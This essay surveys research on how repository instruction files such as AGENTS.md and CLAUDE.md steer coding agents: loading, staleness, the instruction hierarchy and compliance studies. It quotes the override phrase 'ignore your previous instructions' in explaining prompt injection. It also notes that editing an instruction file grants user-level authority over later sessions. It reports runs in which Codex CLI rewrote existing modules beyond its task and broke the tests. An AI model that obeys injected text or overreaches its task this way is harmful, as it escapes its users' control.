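# Can text and code artifacts durably steer the AI agents that later read them?

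## Repository text, the agents that read it, and what "durable" means

Software projects keep their code in repositories, which are shared stores of files with a record of every change. Besides source code, a repository holds a good deal of prose, including documentation, code comments, notes that explain each change and, in the last few years, instruction files for AI agents. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands to finish a software task. It works from what earlier people and agents left behind. Those authors have often moved on by the time the agent reads their text, and they could not have known which model would read it. Whether the text still steers the agent, and for how long, matters in practice to anyone who maintains software. The question resembles an old legal one about how far owners of property can bind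 the people who hold it after them.

### Why an agent depends on text

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into two parts, the language model and the harness. The harness is the software around the model. It loads the instructions, runs the tools and applies checks. The harnesses that come up most often below are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic's glossary describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

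*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes each step of the cycle. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and whatever instructions it has loaded, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user request.

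A model's context is everything it receives as input at a given step. Codex sends the full conversation history with each request and does not rely on OpenAI's servers to store it. If the model opened a file ten steps earlier in a task, the file's text is still in the prompt, and the model processes it again rather than remembering it as a person would.

Contexts have a maximum size, called the context window. When a conversation nears this limit, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, detailed instructions from early in a conversation can get lost this way, so the company advises users to put lasting rules in a file. Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction, which restores the file's full text to the context.

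The break between sessions is sharper, because each session, meaning one run of an agent, starts with an empty conversation. Anthropic wrote, in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." A user can partly get around this by reopening a saved session. Claude Code also lets the model keep notes for itself, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index when a later session begins. But those notes stay on one machine, so a colleague's agent never sees them, and neither does a session in the cloud, which starts from a fresh copy of the repository. When someone else starts an agent on another machine, the committed files and their history are its main link to earlier work.

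### Which text arrives, and when

Some of this text enters the context whether or not the agent looks for it. The clearest case is an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session. AGENTS.md is an open format that many tools read, and CLAUDE.md is the equivalent for Claude Code. The AGENTS.md website describes the format as a README for agents, like the README that introduces a project to human visitors. *Agent READMEs*, a study of 2,303 such files, found implementation details in 69.9% of them, architecture in 67.7%, and build and run commands in 62.3%, but security requirements in only 14.5%.

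Other text loads only when something triggers it or the agent opens it. The table shows how this works in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation. Other harnesses differ in the details.

| Text | When it enters the context |
|---|---|
| Instruction file in the project's root (top-level) folder | At the start of every session, in full |
| Instruction file in a subfolder | When the agent first works with a file in that subfolder |
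| Rule tied to particular files | When the agent opens a matching file |
| Skill (a packaged workflow or piece of know-how) | Name and short description at the start; the instructions when a task calls for them; attached files only if the agent opens them |
| Settings and hooks | Usually not at all, because the harness acts on them directly |
| Comments, names and existing code | When the agent opens the file or a search returns the line |
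| Commit messages (the notes attached to changes) | When the agent looks at the project's history |
| Saved plans and other documents | When the agent opens them |

A lot can depend on the trigger. Suppose a project keeps its rules in AGENTS.md and has a one-line CLAUDE.md beside it. If that line is an import, written @AGENTS.md, the harness copies the rules into the context. If the line is a sentence asking Claude to read AGENTS.md, the rules arrive only if the model decides to open the file. Two projects with the same rules and the same apparent intention can therefore end up with differently informed agents. (The route may affect the text's authority too, since models learn in training to rank users' messages above text that tools return, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy.)

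Settings and hooks act on the harness, not on the model's judgement. A hook is a script that runs at a fixed point, such as before each command or after each edit. Anthropic describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook for anything that must happen whatever the model decides. Few projects use hooks. Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*, looked for eight kinds of agent configuration in 36,710 actively maintained software projects. They found at least one kind in 4,738 projects, of which 4,463 had an instruction file and 101 had a hook. The count understates enforcement because it leaves out the ordinary tests and commit checks that apply to people and agents alike. Still, nearly all the projects that configure agents do so with text that a model can disregard.

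In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched the same 36,710 projects for saved plans, the outlines that an agent or developer writes before a task. They found 85 files in ten projects, 66 of them in one project, and 78 of the 85 had not changed since the commit that added them. An agent that later reads one of these plans may be unable to tell from it whether anyone carried it out.

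The code itself can also influence an agent, even though nobody writes a function name as an order to one. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* advises users to keep their code clean because Claude "follows patterns and conventions that already exist in your codebase." Most text in a repository isn't addressed to agents, but an agent can hardly do its task without reading some of it.

### How common instruction files are

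The most recent count, from October 2026, is in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026). It covers 22,854 recently active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the root folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most-starred. The share ranged from 13.0% of C projects to 40.8% of TypeScript projects. The median project's instructions ran to 818 words. On average, about half of the statements were rules, and the rest described the project or pointed to commands and other files.

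Agent configuration and guidance files are more common in newer projects. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found them in 48.2% of 12,794 projects created after late August 2025, compared with 12.3% of 127,670 older ones. Another 11.8% of the new projects mentioned agent files only in .gitignore, which lists files that the version-control program Git should leave out of the shared record. Developers on those projects seem to use agents but keep the accompanying files to themselves, so the files can't steer other developers' agents.

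The 12.3% and 26.3% figures conflict less than they seem to. Robbes and colleagues measured in April 2026 and included projects with as few as ten stars, while Zarzycki counted six months later and included only projects with at least 1,000.

The files are much scarcer across all public code. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories and found Claude's configuration files in 21,078 projects in April 2026 and in none in December 2024. The growth from zero is a safer finding than the total, which may well be too low. Robbes and colleagues got about 110,000 matches for CLAUDE.md from GitHub's own search as early as October 2025.

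These counts don't measure whether the files work. Writing for the foundation that looks after the format, Griffiths (2026) says in *Measuring AGENTS.md* that "adoption isn't evidence." Having the files doesn't prove that a project uses the agent, either. Khosravani and Mockus found commits marked as Claude's in only 63.6% of the projects that had its configuration files, though the true share is probably higher because many agents' commits carry no mark.

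### Text in the context and text in training

Text can also reach a model through training. Companies train language models on very large collections of text, including public code, and training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Text in the context changes no parameters and affects the model only while it is there. Text from the two routes can conflict. Zarzycki found 44 projects in which Next.js, a framework for building websites, had added a block to the instruction file warning that the framework may no longer match what the model learned in training.

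Some authors now write in the hope that future models will absorb their knowledge or views through training. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, doubts that this will achieve much. On sensitive subjects, Alexander expects companies' later training, which shapes how a model behaves, to override whatever the original texts argued. Even if it doesn't, a model that averages over everything it has read will give a single essay almost no weight, and a model that can think the question through will get further than the essay did. Influence requires something between the two, and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would supply it. Alexander is also uncomfortable with the prospect of success, and asks how far an author's "dead hand" should reach into descendants' lives. An instruction file largely avoids the problem of having too little influence, because the agent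 reads the whole file when it works and the text doesn't have to compete with other training data to affect the model's parameters. A maintainer can also change the file before the next session, whereas editing a text after a model has trained on it doesn't change what that model learned. How long repository text keeps steering agents therefore depends mostly on what enters their context.

### Four tests of durability

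A piece of repository text can outlast one kind of change and fail at another, so it helps to break "durable" into four tests:

1. Next session: does the text still act on an agent that starts afresh?
2. Changed code: does it still act after the code around it has changed?
3. New model: does it still act when a different model reads it?
4. Removal: does it still act when someone with editing rights wants it gone?

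An instruction typed into a chat fails the next-session test unless someone reopens that chat or the model saves a note of it. A root instruction file passes, but a skill or a comment passes only in sessions where the agent has reason to read it.

Changes to the code are a harder test of whether text is durable, and an instruction that passes can still be wrong. One of Anthropic's sample instructions tells the agent which folder holds a project's API handlers, the code that answers requests from other programs. If that line is in the root file and the folder moves, the line keeps loading but is now false, or stale. If it is instead in a rule that loads only for files in the old folder, no files match after the move, and the line stops loading without notice. The author wanted neither result, but only the stale line can send an agent to the wrong place. Someone who finds such a line has to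 work out whether it still serves its purpose, which is often unstated. In Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of directives gave no reason.

A new model may be the same company's next release or a competitor's model in another harness. Sometimes the model does not receive the text. Claude Code could not read AGENTS.md directly until September 2026, so projects needed an import or another workaround to get the file into Claude's context. When the model does receive the text, it may no longer have the weakness the text was written to address. Claude Code's audit command looks for instructions written for older models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes a similar point about harnesses, which "encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own" and can go stale as models improve.

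Most repository text fails the removal test. Anyone who can commit to a project can delete a line from its instruction file, and although Git keeps the old version, the harness loads only the current one. Under Claude Code's default settings, a developer can also stop the shared AGENTS.md from loading in their own sessions by adding a private CLAUDE.local.md to the project. An organisation can install a central instruction file that developers cannot exclude by name, but developers can start a session with all such files switched off. AGENTS.md's designers meant it to be easy to change, and tell maintainers to treat it as "living documentation."

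The law of trusts starts from the opposite aim. In a trust, a settlor sets terms for some property, and a trustee holds the property and must carry out those terms for the benefit of other people, the beneficiaries. Courts enforce the terms, even long after the settlor has died. Lawyers use the term "dead-hand control" for the power a dead person still has over property through terms set in life or by will. The roles carry over loosely to a repository: whoever writes an instruction file resembles the settlor, the agent resembles the trustee, and the people who depend on the software resemble the beneficiaries. The clearest difference is that a maintainer can simply delete an instruction, while a trustee can't do the same with a term they dislike. But judges have spent centuries dealing with terms that outlived the circumstances they were written for, and instruction files for agents have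 existed for only a few years.

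## How an instruction file gets its authority, even when it is out of date

Many instruction files describe code that has since changed. Suppose a team's programs once reported their progress with print, the Python function that writes text to the screen, and someone put "Use print() for progress messages" in the project's CLAUDE.md. The team later moved every module to logging, Python's standard system for recording messages, but nobody updated the file. An agent that adds a feature now finds print in the instructions and logging in the code. Xu and Wu (2026) tested agents on conflicts of this kind in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, and the new code followed the outdated file about nine times in ten.

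### From the disk to the model

When a session starts, Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and inserts its text into a user message, directly after the system prompt (the agent maker's standing instructions). This message has the same role as one the developer types. Above the file's text, Claude Code adds a preamble stating that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written," but it does not check whether the model complies.

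Codex CLI does much the same with AGENTS.md. It puts the file's text in a user message, inside a tag labelled INSTRUCTIONS, under the heading "AGENTS.md instructions for" followed by the project's path. The message has no emphatic preamble.

Both tools also load a user-level file, which sits in the developer's home folder and applies to all their projects. Its text comes before the project file's text in the same message. In the example, the model receives the system prompt, the developer's personal preferences, the team's line about print, and finally the request for a new feature.

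So far the model has received none of the code. It receives the text of a module such as inventory.py, with its calls to logger.info, only when it opens the file, and that text arrives as tool output. All of the agent's information about how the team logs messages today comes from such output.

An agent may never see text that its harness doesn't load. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) studied projects that keep their rules for AI contributions in ordinary files such as CONTRIBUTING.md. Agents opened the policy file in only 3.5% of 347 runs under normal conditions.

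### The instruction hierarchy

A coding agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, including web pages, error messages and other people's source files. Any of it could contain a sentence like "ignore your previous instructions." If the model obeyed every such sentence, anyone who could put text in front of the agent could redirect it. AI companies train models to resist this attack, known as prompt injection, by ranking messages according to their source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) traces the ranking to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues, which put system messages first, user messages second and tool output last. OpenAI has since added a level between the system and the user for developers who build applications on its models.

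Guo and colleagues define the ordering precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all responses the model could give. Take the messages in order of rank, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one, and otherwise ignores it. If the system prompt in the example doesn't mention progress messages, the user message with CLAUDE.md narrows the acceptable responses to those that use print. If inventory.py contained a comment telling agents to use logging instead, no response could satisfy both instructions, and the model would have to ignore the lower-ranking comment. A call to logger.info isn't an instruction, so strictly speaking the ranking doesn't apply to it.

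To train models on this ordering, Guo and colleagues built simple tasks, each with a high-ranking instruction (for instance, to include the word "kiwi") and a short program to check whether the response complied. A second model wrote lower-ranking messages meant to make the first model fail, and revised them after seeing which attempts worked. The first model earned a reward for following the high-ranking instruction. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so that the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything. Across 16 tests, the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The training covered only conflicts between instructions, not conflicts between an instruction and code that follows a different convention.

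OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, turns the ranking into levels of authority. At the top are root rules, which no message can override. Below them come system messages, developer messages, user messages and finally guidelines, which are defaults that context can displace. Tool output has no authority, and neither does quoted text inside any message, unless an instruction with authority delegates some to it. Three further provisions bear on instruction files:

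- A later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level. If the developer's request includes "use logging here", the request should prevail over the print line, although both reach the model as user messages.
- Models should respect the intent behind an instruction as well as its letter.
- An instruction doesn't apply if the model suspects that it is mistaken.

Models follow this scheme imperfectly. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) found that several models were better at resisting unauthorised tool actions than at ignoring injected text that changed the language or facts of an answer. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026),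 current models also do poorly when two instructions set different goals rather than different constraints on how to reach a goal.

The ranking depends on the type of message, which the harness sets, and not on who wrote the text. A sentence that has no authority in a code comment gains the user's authority once it is in AGENTS.md, because the harness delivers that file in a user message. Anyone who can edit the file, or persuade a maintainer to accept an edit, therefore gains the same authority over later sessions on the project. The defence against injected text offers little help here, so changes to an instruction file need at least as careful a review as changes to code. The harness also delivers a line written two years ago in the same way as one written this morning.

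### How often the files go stale

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked for references to things that no longer exist, a form of staleness that a program can detect. They drew a random sample of 356 public repositories from the dataset of Galster and colleagues and ran an existing checker, originally built for README files and wikis, on the 612 instruction files in them. The checker picks out anything that looks like the name of a function, a file or some other piece of code. It flags a name as stale if the name appears in the source code from when developers first committed the instruction file but not in the current code. It flagged 230 references in 82 repositories, or 23.0% of the sample. One was a reference in an AGENTS.md file to a script that was no longer in the project.

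That percentage could be too high or too low. One author inspected 50 of the flagged references by hand and judged 32 (64%) genuine. Twelve were false alarms, such as common English words that had once appeared in the code, and six were unclear. Half or more of the affected repositories had only one flagged reference, so a fair number of the 82 may have no real problem. But the checker also misses references added after the file's first version. It looks only for names that have vanished from the source code, so it also misses an outdated convention if the names in it still appear somewhere in the project. Treude and Baltes call their result a feasibility signal, not a precise estimate of how common the problem is.

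Outdated conventions may well be the bigger gap. Zarzycki found that 74.4% of repositories with instruction files had at least one rule about code conventions and quality, a higher share than for any other subject. Nobody seems to have measured how many of those rules still match the code.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 441 repositories from 27 companies and found that developers committed 73.8% of AI configuration files once and never modified them. Only 217 of the repositories had any such file, though, and that percentage covers settings and definitions of specialised agents as well as instruction files. The study covered about 14 months, so many of the files were young. An unmodified file can also still be accurate, so the figure is better evidence of neglect than of error. But files that never change after the first commit can stay correct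 only where the code they describe doesn't change either.

Busy, well-maintained projects also have outdated instruction files, at least for a while. Supabase, which makes a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web interfaces. For the next 13 days, one of its skill files still described the dashboard as using React 18 and advised agents to avoid React 19 patterns. In the Codex CLI repository, an AGENTS.md file directed agents for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed. Xu and Wu report both cases and note that the maintainers eventually corrected the files. These repairs were quick by the standards of documentation, but every agent that loaded either file before it was corrected received the wrong instruction.

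### What agents did with a stale file

For their experiment, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, a passing set of tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature involved four or five choices between two conventions, such as print or logging, and the request didn't mention which to use. The projects covered 16 kinds of choice, including how to store amounts of money and how to signal errors. In each project, the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file called for the other. For every kind of choice, the two conventions swapped roles in some projects, so a model's general preference for logging, for example, couldn't produce the overall result.

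Two agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol), each attempted every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user-level file and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs. The sentence is an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply.

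Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the stale file and 4.2% matched the code. With it, 658 of 720 (91.4%) matched the code. The table shows the results by agent.

| | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex CLI, without the sentence | Codex CLI, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
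| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Claude Code had plainly read the existing code. In the print task, its final reply noted that the existing modules used logging while CLAUDE.md specified print, yet its new code used print. In another run, it listed several conventions in the existing modules "which go against CLAUDE.md", as though the code needed correcting. With the sentence in place, it used logging and listed the conflicts for the developer to resolve.

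Codex CLI usually followed the file without comment. In 20 runs it also rewrote existing modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. Xu and Wu then restored the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, an outdated style rule in AGENTS.md required plain text constants where the code used an enumeration (a fixed set of named values). The agent replaced the enumeration, and the tests could no longer import it.

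These were small, artificial projects, and each agent worked unattended. A developer who read Claude Code's reply could have asked it to switch to logging, though that would have taken a second round of work. But agents also follow instruction files over existing code in real projects. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, had agents extend four open-source programs in which all the related code returned data in one format. Without a rule, none of 120 runs used the alternative format. When the instruction file required it, 117 of 120 runs used it and passed the tests.

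### What the added sentence proves about rank

Xu and Wu attribute their results to the instruction hierarchy. The model is trained to rank user messages above tool output, and the print line reaches it in a user message, while the logging calls reach it as tool output. They therefore predicted, correctly, that agents would follow a stale file even after noticing the conflict, and that a user-level sentence favouring the code would reverse the outcome.

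The experiment rules out several simpler explanations. The stale line had the same wording and the same place in the context in both conditions, so the agents could evidently find and apply the current convention. The added sentence came before the project's file in the same message, so it didn't work by being the last thing the model read. The file's influence also doesn't depend on the capital letters in Claude Code's preamble, because Codex CLI has no such preamble and still followed the file in 93.9% of its choices.

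The second prediction is a weak test of rank, though. The sentence covers the agent's exact situation, so any model that follows instructions well should change course after reading it, whatever led it to choose print before.

At least two other explanations fit. "Use print()" is a command, whereas a call to logger.info is only an example, and a model might favour commands over examples even if both arrived by the same route. Or the model may be reasonably inferring what the team wants. Teams often decide on a change before they update the code, so an instruction to use print beside code that uses logging could mean that the team is moving to print. A new employee might well follow the written style guide for the same reason. Claude Code's remark about code that goes against CLAUDE.md fits this second explanation fairly well.

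Separating these explanations would require an experiment that keeps the stale line's wording fixed and varies only whether agents receive it in a user message or find it in a file they open. Xu and Wu didn't run one, but an earlier study they cite comes close, partly by accident. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) put ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md and wrote a codebase that contradicted either four of the rules or all ten. In all 39 trials, across two harnesses, agents followed the document on every contested decision, even when it prescribed the worse practice. For example, one rule called for dividing money into floating-point numbers, which can cause rounding errors, while the existing code used whole cents.

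STYLE.md isn't one of the standard instruction files, and the paper's appendix suggests that the tasks told agents to reread it. The agents therefore probably received it as tool output, as they did the code, but they still followed it. Rank can explain this only if the task gave the document authority. Under the *Model Spec*, a user's instruction can delegate authority to tool output, and telling an agent to reread a standard arguably does that. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open, because their trials can't separate the effect of authority from the effects of the difference between prose and code or the order in which the agent read them.

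Zhu and colleagues kept the route the same and varied the instruction's form. They asked agents to add a feature to a small web application in which all the existing code reflected the same choice. The task text contained either a written rule requiring the alternative or a snippet of code demonstrating it. Both were part of the user's request, so they outranked the existing code. Agents followed the rule in 59 of 60 runs, but the snippet in only 38 of 60. GPT-6 Sol followed the snippet every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it in 8 of 15 runs for one choice and in none of 15 for the other. If rank alone determined what agents followed, the snippet should have worked about as well as the rule for both models. However, the rule also included a statement that it took precedence over existing code, and the snippet did not, so form may not explain the whole difference.

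The same study does support one part of Xu and Wu's account. The written rule succeeded in 60 of 60 runs whether Zhu and colleagues put it in the task text or in the instruction file. A rule that the harness loads from disk seems to influence the agent about as much as one the developer types.

The hierarchy also doesn't clearly require an agent to obey a stale line. The *Model Spec* tells models to disregard an instruction they suspect is mistaken, and an agent that has just read several modules full of logging calls has some grounds for suspicion. Tool output has no authority to give orders, but it can be evidence that an order rests on an outdated assumption. Claude Code may have weighed such evidence in some cases, since it followed the file less than half the time for two of the 16 kinds of choice, money and configuration. Xu and Wu don't explain these exceptions. Perhaps new code that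 stores money differently from the code around it is more likely to malfunction than new code that prints its messages instead of logging them.

Their account is also less well documented for Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, than for the other agent, because the sources they cite on how models learn the ranking come from OpenAI.

The instruction file's rank probably explains a good part of its influence, but agents seem to favor a written rule over code even when both have the same rank. If so, a harness that delivered the file as tool output might make agents less likely to follow its correct lines without reliably stopping them from following the outdated ones.

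### When the code is the outdated source

The harm a wrong rule does is easier to establish than the reason agents follow it. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents the same kinds of decision under three conditions, with ten trials in each. Agents chose the better practice in 100% of decisions when a written standard agreed with the code, in 33% when they had no standard and only the code to learn from, and in none when the standard prescribed the worse practice. Deleting an outdated standard is therefore better than keeping it, and correcting it is better still.

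The 33% shows that existing code can be a weak guide when no instruction mentions it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, agents departed from their usual choice to match the existing code in 359 of 360 runs, but the task had asked them to follow existing conventions. Xu and Wu's sentence is a similar request that covers every project at once, and it works without anyone having to find the outdated line first.

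That convenience is risky because the code isn't always the more current source. The file was out of date in all 40 of Xu and Wu's projects, but teams also write rules because they want the code to change. On the first day of a move from print to logging, for example, the new rule calls for logging while every existing module still uses print. An agent whose user-level file tells it to prefer the code might keep adding print, and the move would stall. Zhu and colleagues' rules avoided ambiguity by stating that they took precedence over existing code. Neither research team tested what happens when such a rule conflicts with a standing instruction to prefer the code.

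Xu and Wu would like model makers to train models to distinguish rules from descriptions. An agent can check a description such as "We use print for progress messages" against the code, but nothing in the code could show a rule such as "Run the tests before you commit" to be false. Agents would have many descriptions to check, since Zarzycki classed 29.8% of the statements in an average project's instructions as descriptions. The line in the example, "Use print() for progress messages", is harder to classify because it has the form of a rule. It might be a decision about future code or a record of how the code once looked, and an agent can't tell which from the line alone.

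## How closely agents follow instruction files, and what that does to their work

Whether agents follow instruction files is a separate question from whether the files improve their work. An agent can follow a file closely and write worse code as a result, as happened with Xu and Wu's stale files. It can also write exactly the code a file calls for when it would have written the same code without the file. Most studies measure only compliance or only the quality of the work, and their results look more contradictory than they are if a reader confuses the two.

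### Following a rule, or doing the same thing anyway

Only a rule that goes against a model's habits can show whether an instruction file has any effect. If a file says "Give variables meaningful names" and an agent's new code has meaningful names throughout, a reviewer would count that as compliance. But current models choose sensible names anyway, so deleting the line would probably change nothing.

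In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) around this distinction. They assembled a library of 642 rules, starting from a survey of instruction files and contributor guides in public projects, and wrote 60 coding tasks that each run over several user messages. Each task had 25 to 35 rules, spread across the system prompt, the project's instruction file, the descriptions of tools and skills, and the user's messages. Twelve models attempted each task three times. Huang and colleagues scored each rule separately, regardless of whether the task succeeded, which produced 37,616 verdicts of "followed" or "broken" on 256 different rules.

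The researchers tested which rules went against the models' habits by having nine models do the tasks without the relevant rule. If at least five of the nine behaved the same way, that behaviour counted as the default. This test classified 287 rules in the library. For the others, the researchers used earlier labels, some of which they can no longer trace.

All 12 models did worse on rules that opposed a default. Accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% over all rules, with Claude Opus 4.7 highest, and from 66.1% to 78.6% on rules that opposed a default. The average drop was 5.8 percentage points, but this understates the contrast because rules that opposed a default supply just over half of all verdicts and so count in both numbers. When the two kinds of rule are separated, average accuracy is roughly 72% for rules that opposed a default and 84% for the rest. Agents therefore usually changed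 their behaviour when a rule required it, but failed to do so more than a quarter of the time.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, because a language model, GPT-5.2, helped decide 86.8% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample, the two models agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 comparable verdicts. The evidence for the drop itself is stronger, because it was larger, at 13.1 points, among verdicts that a program could reach without a model judge, though those verdicts covered a different mix of rules.

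In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Huang and colleagues tested which rules agents follow when two conflict. They took four pairs of contradictory style rules, put one rule of each pair in one place and its opposite in another, then swapped them. Across nine older models, rules in the system prompt, the instruction file and the user's message tied for first, followed by rules in tool descriptions and then those in skill descriptions. The instruction hierarchy would have put the system prompt ahead of the other two. Only six of the nine models showed exactly the observed order, and four pairs of rules is a small sample. Still, a maintainer who moves a rule from the instruction file to a skill description may give it less weight in a conflict, even though agents followed uncontradicted rules about equally often in both places (79.1% and 78.6%).

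### One odd comment, 1,650 sessions

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested a rule that no agent would follow by accident. The instruction file required every new or modified function to begin with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit system. A program checked each function. In sessions without the file, none of the 1,669 functions that agents wrote had the comment. With a 250-line file that had the rule at the top, 67.7% of functions did.

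The experiment covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most using Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two TypeScript projects. McMillan varied four instruction-file features that developers often worry about. The table gives the results for the main project.

| Feature | Versions compared | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Top, a quarter of the way down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
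| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradiction in a second file | Absent; present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For length and contradiction, a further analysis favoured "no effect" by about ten to one and nineteen to one, respectively. For position and number of files, the data rule out effects larger than about six points, but not smaller ones.

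These results may not hold in more extreme cases. The contradiction was fairly mild, since AGENTS.md banned comments inside function bodies but did not mention the tracking comment. A line that explicitly forbade the tracking comment might have had more effect. Some projects also have instruction files of several thousand lines, ten times longer than anything McMillan tried. But most projects in Zarzycki's census have far shorter files than that, so file length probably doesn't decide whether agents follow their instructions.

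The task made far more difference. Agents added the comment to 84.4% of functions when they built a button, but to only 45.1% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. The sidebar was the only task that consisted mainly of changing old code, so the experiment can't show whether changing old code caused the lower compliance. Results also differed by model. With the same instruction file, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, added the comment to 54.9% of functions, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet.

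Compliance also fell as a session went on. With each additional function an agent wrote, the odds that it included the comment (the chance that it did divided by the chance that it didn't) fell by 5.6% on average. At that rate, compliance that started at 70% would fall to about 57% after ten more functions.

Results varied widely around the average. When agents built an analytics dashboard, the odds of adding the comment fell by about 17% with each function, but when they added a login system there was no overall decline. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. Agents still added the comment 55% of the time after that, so they had not simply stopped following the rule. The pattern also depended partly on the type of file. In the dashboard and sidebar tasks, the comment became rarer in files for individual interface components, but agents kept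 adding it throughout in files for whole pages and layouts.

McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not set out to test for it, so the result needs to be replicated. The sessions were fairly short, so the rule was presumably still in the context each time an agent left the comment out. If the result holds up, an instruction can become less effective within an hour's work even while its full text is still in the context. McMillan suggests hooks that repeat the rule during the session, backed by automatic checks on the finished code.

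After adjusting for differences between tasks, McMillan found no detectable relation between whether an agent added the audit comment and whether its code passed the tests. That is unsurprising for an audit comment, but many real rules also have no effect on test results. A team may have good reasons to want logging instead of print, but ordinary tests won't pass or fail based on whether an agent follows that rule.

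### Four studies of whether the work improves

Researchers have nevertheless mostly used tests to judge whether instruction files improve an agent's work. Four studies reached results that seem hard to reconcile. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) found that the files made no significant difference to success and raised costs. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang et al., 2026) found that agents finished sooner with a file. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), by the independent researcher Khatri, compared two agents and found no measurable effect on correctness. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) reported that the files did help, but that rules picked at random helped as much as rules written by experts.

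| Study | Agents | Tasks | Result with instruction files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex (with two models), Qwen Code | 138 from 12 lesser-known projects, 300 from popular ones | No significant change in success; cost up by over 20% |
| Lulla and colleagues | Codex | 124 small changes in 10 projects | Median time down 28.6%, median output tokens down 16.6%; correctness not tested |
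| Khatri | Claude Code, Codex | 17 in 3 projects | No measurable change in success |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code | 58 that the agent solves only some of the time | Success up from 50.0% to between 56.9% and 63.8% |

(Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write text, and companies charge by the token.)

### Why obedient agents cost more and succeed no more often

Gloaguen and colleagues needed two sets of tasks because the usual benchmarks predate instruction files. The first has 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of real bug reports from popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file, so the researchers let each agent generate one with its own setup command. The second has 138 new tasks from 12 projects whose developers had committed an instruction file. The researchers ran these tasks with no file, with a generated file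 and with the developers' file.

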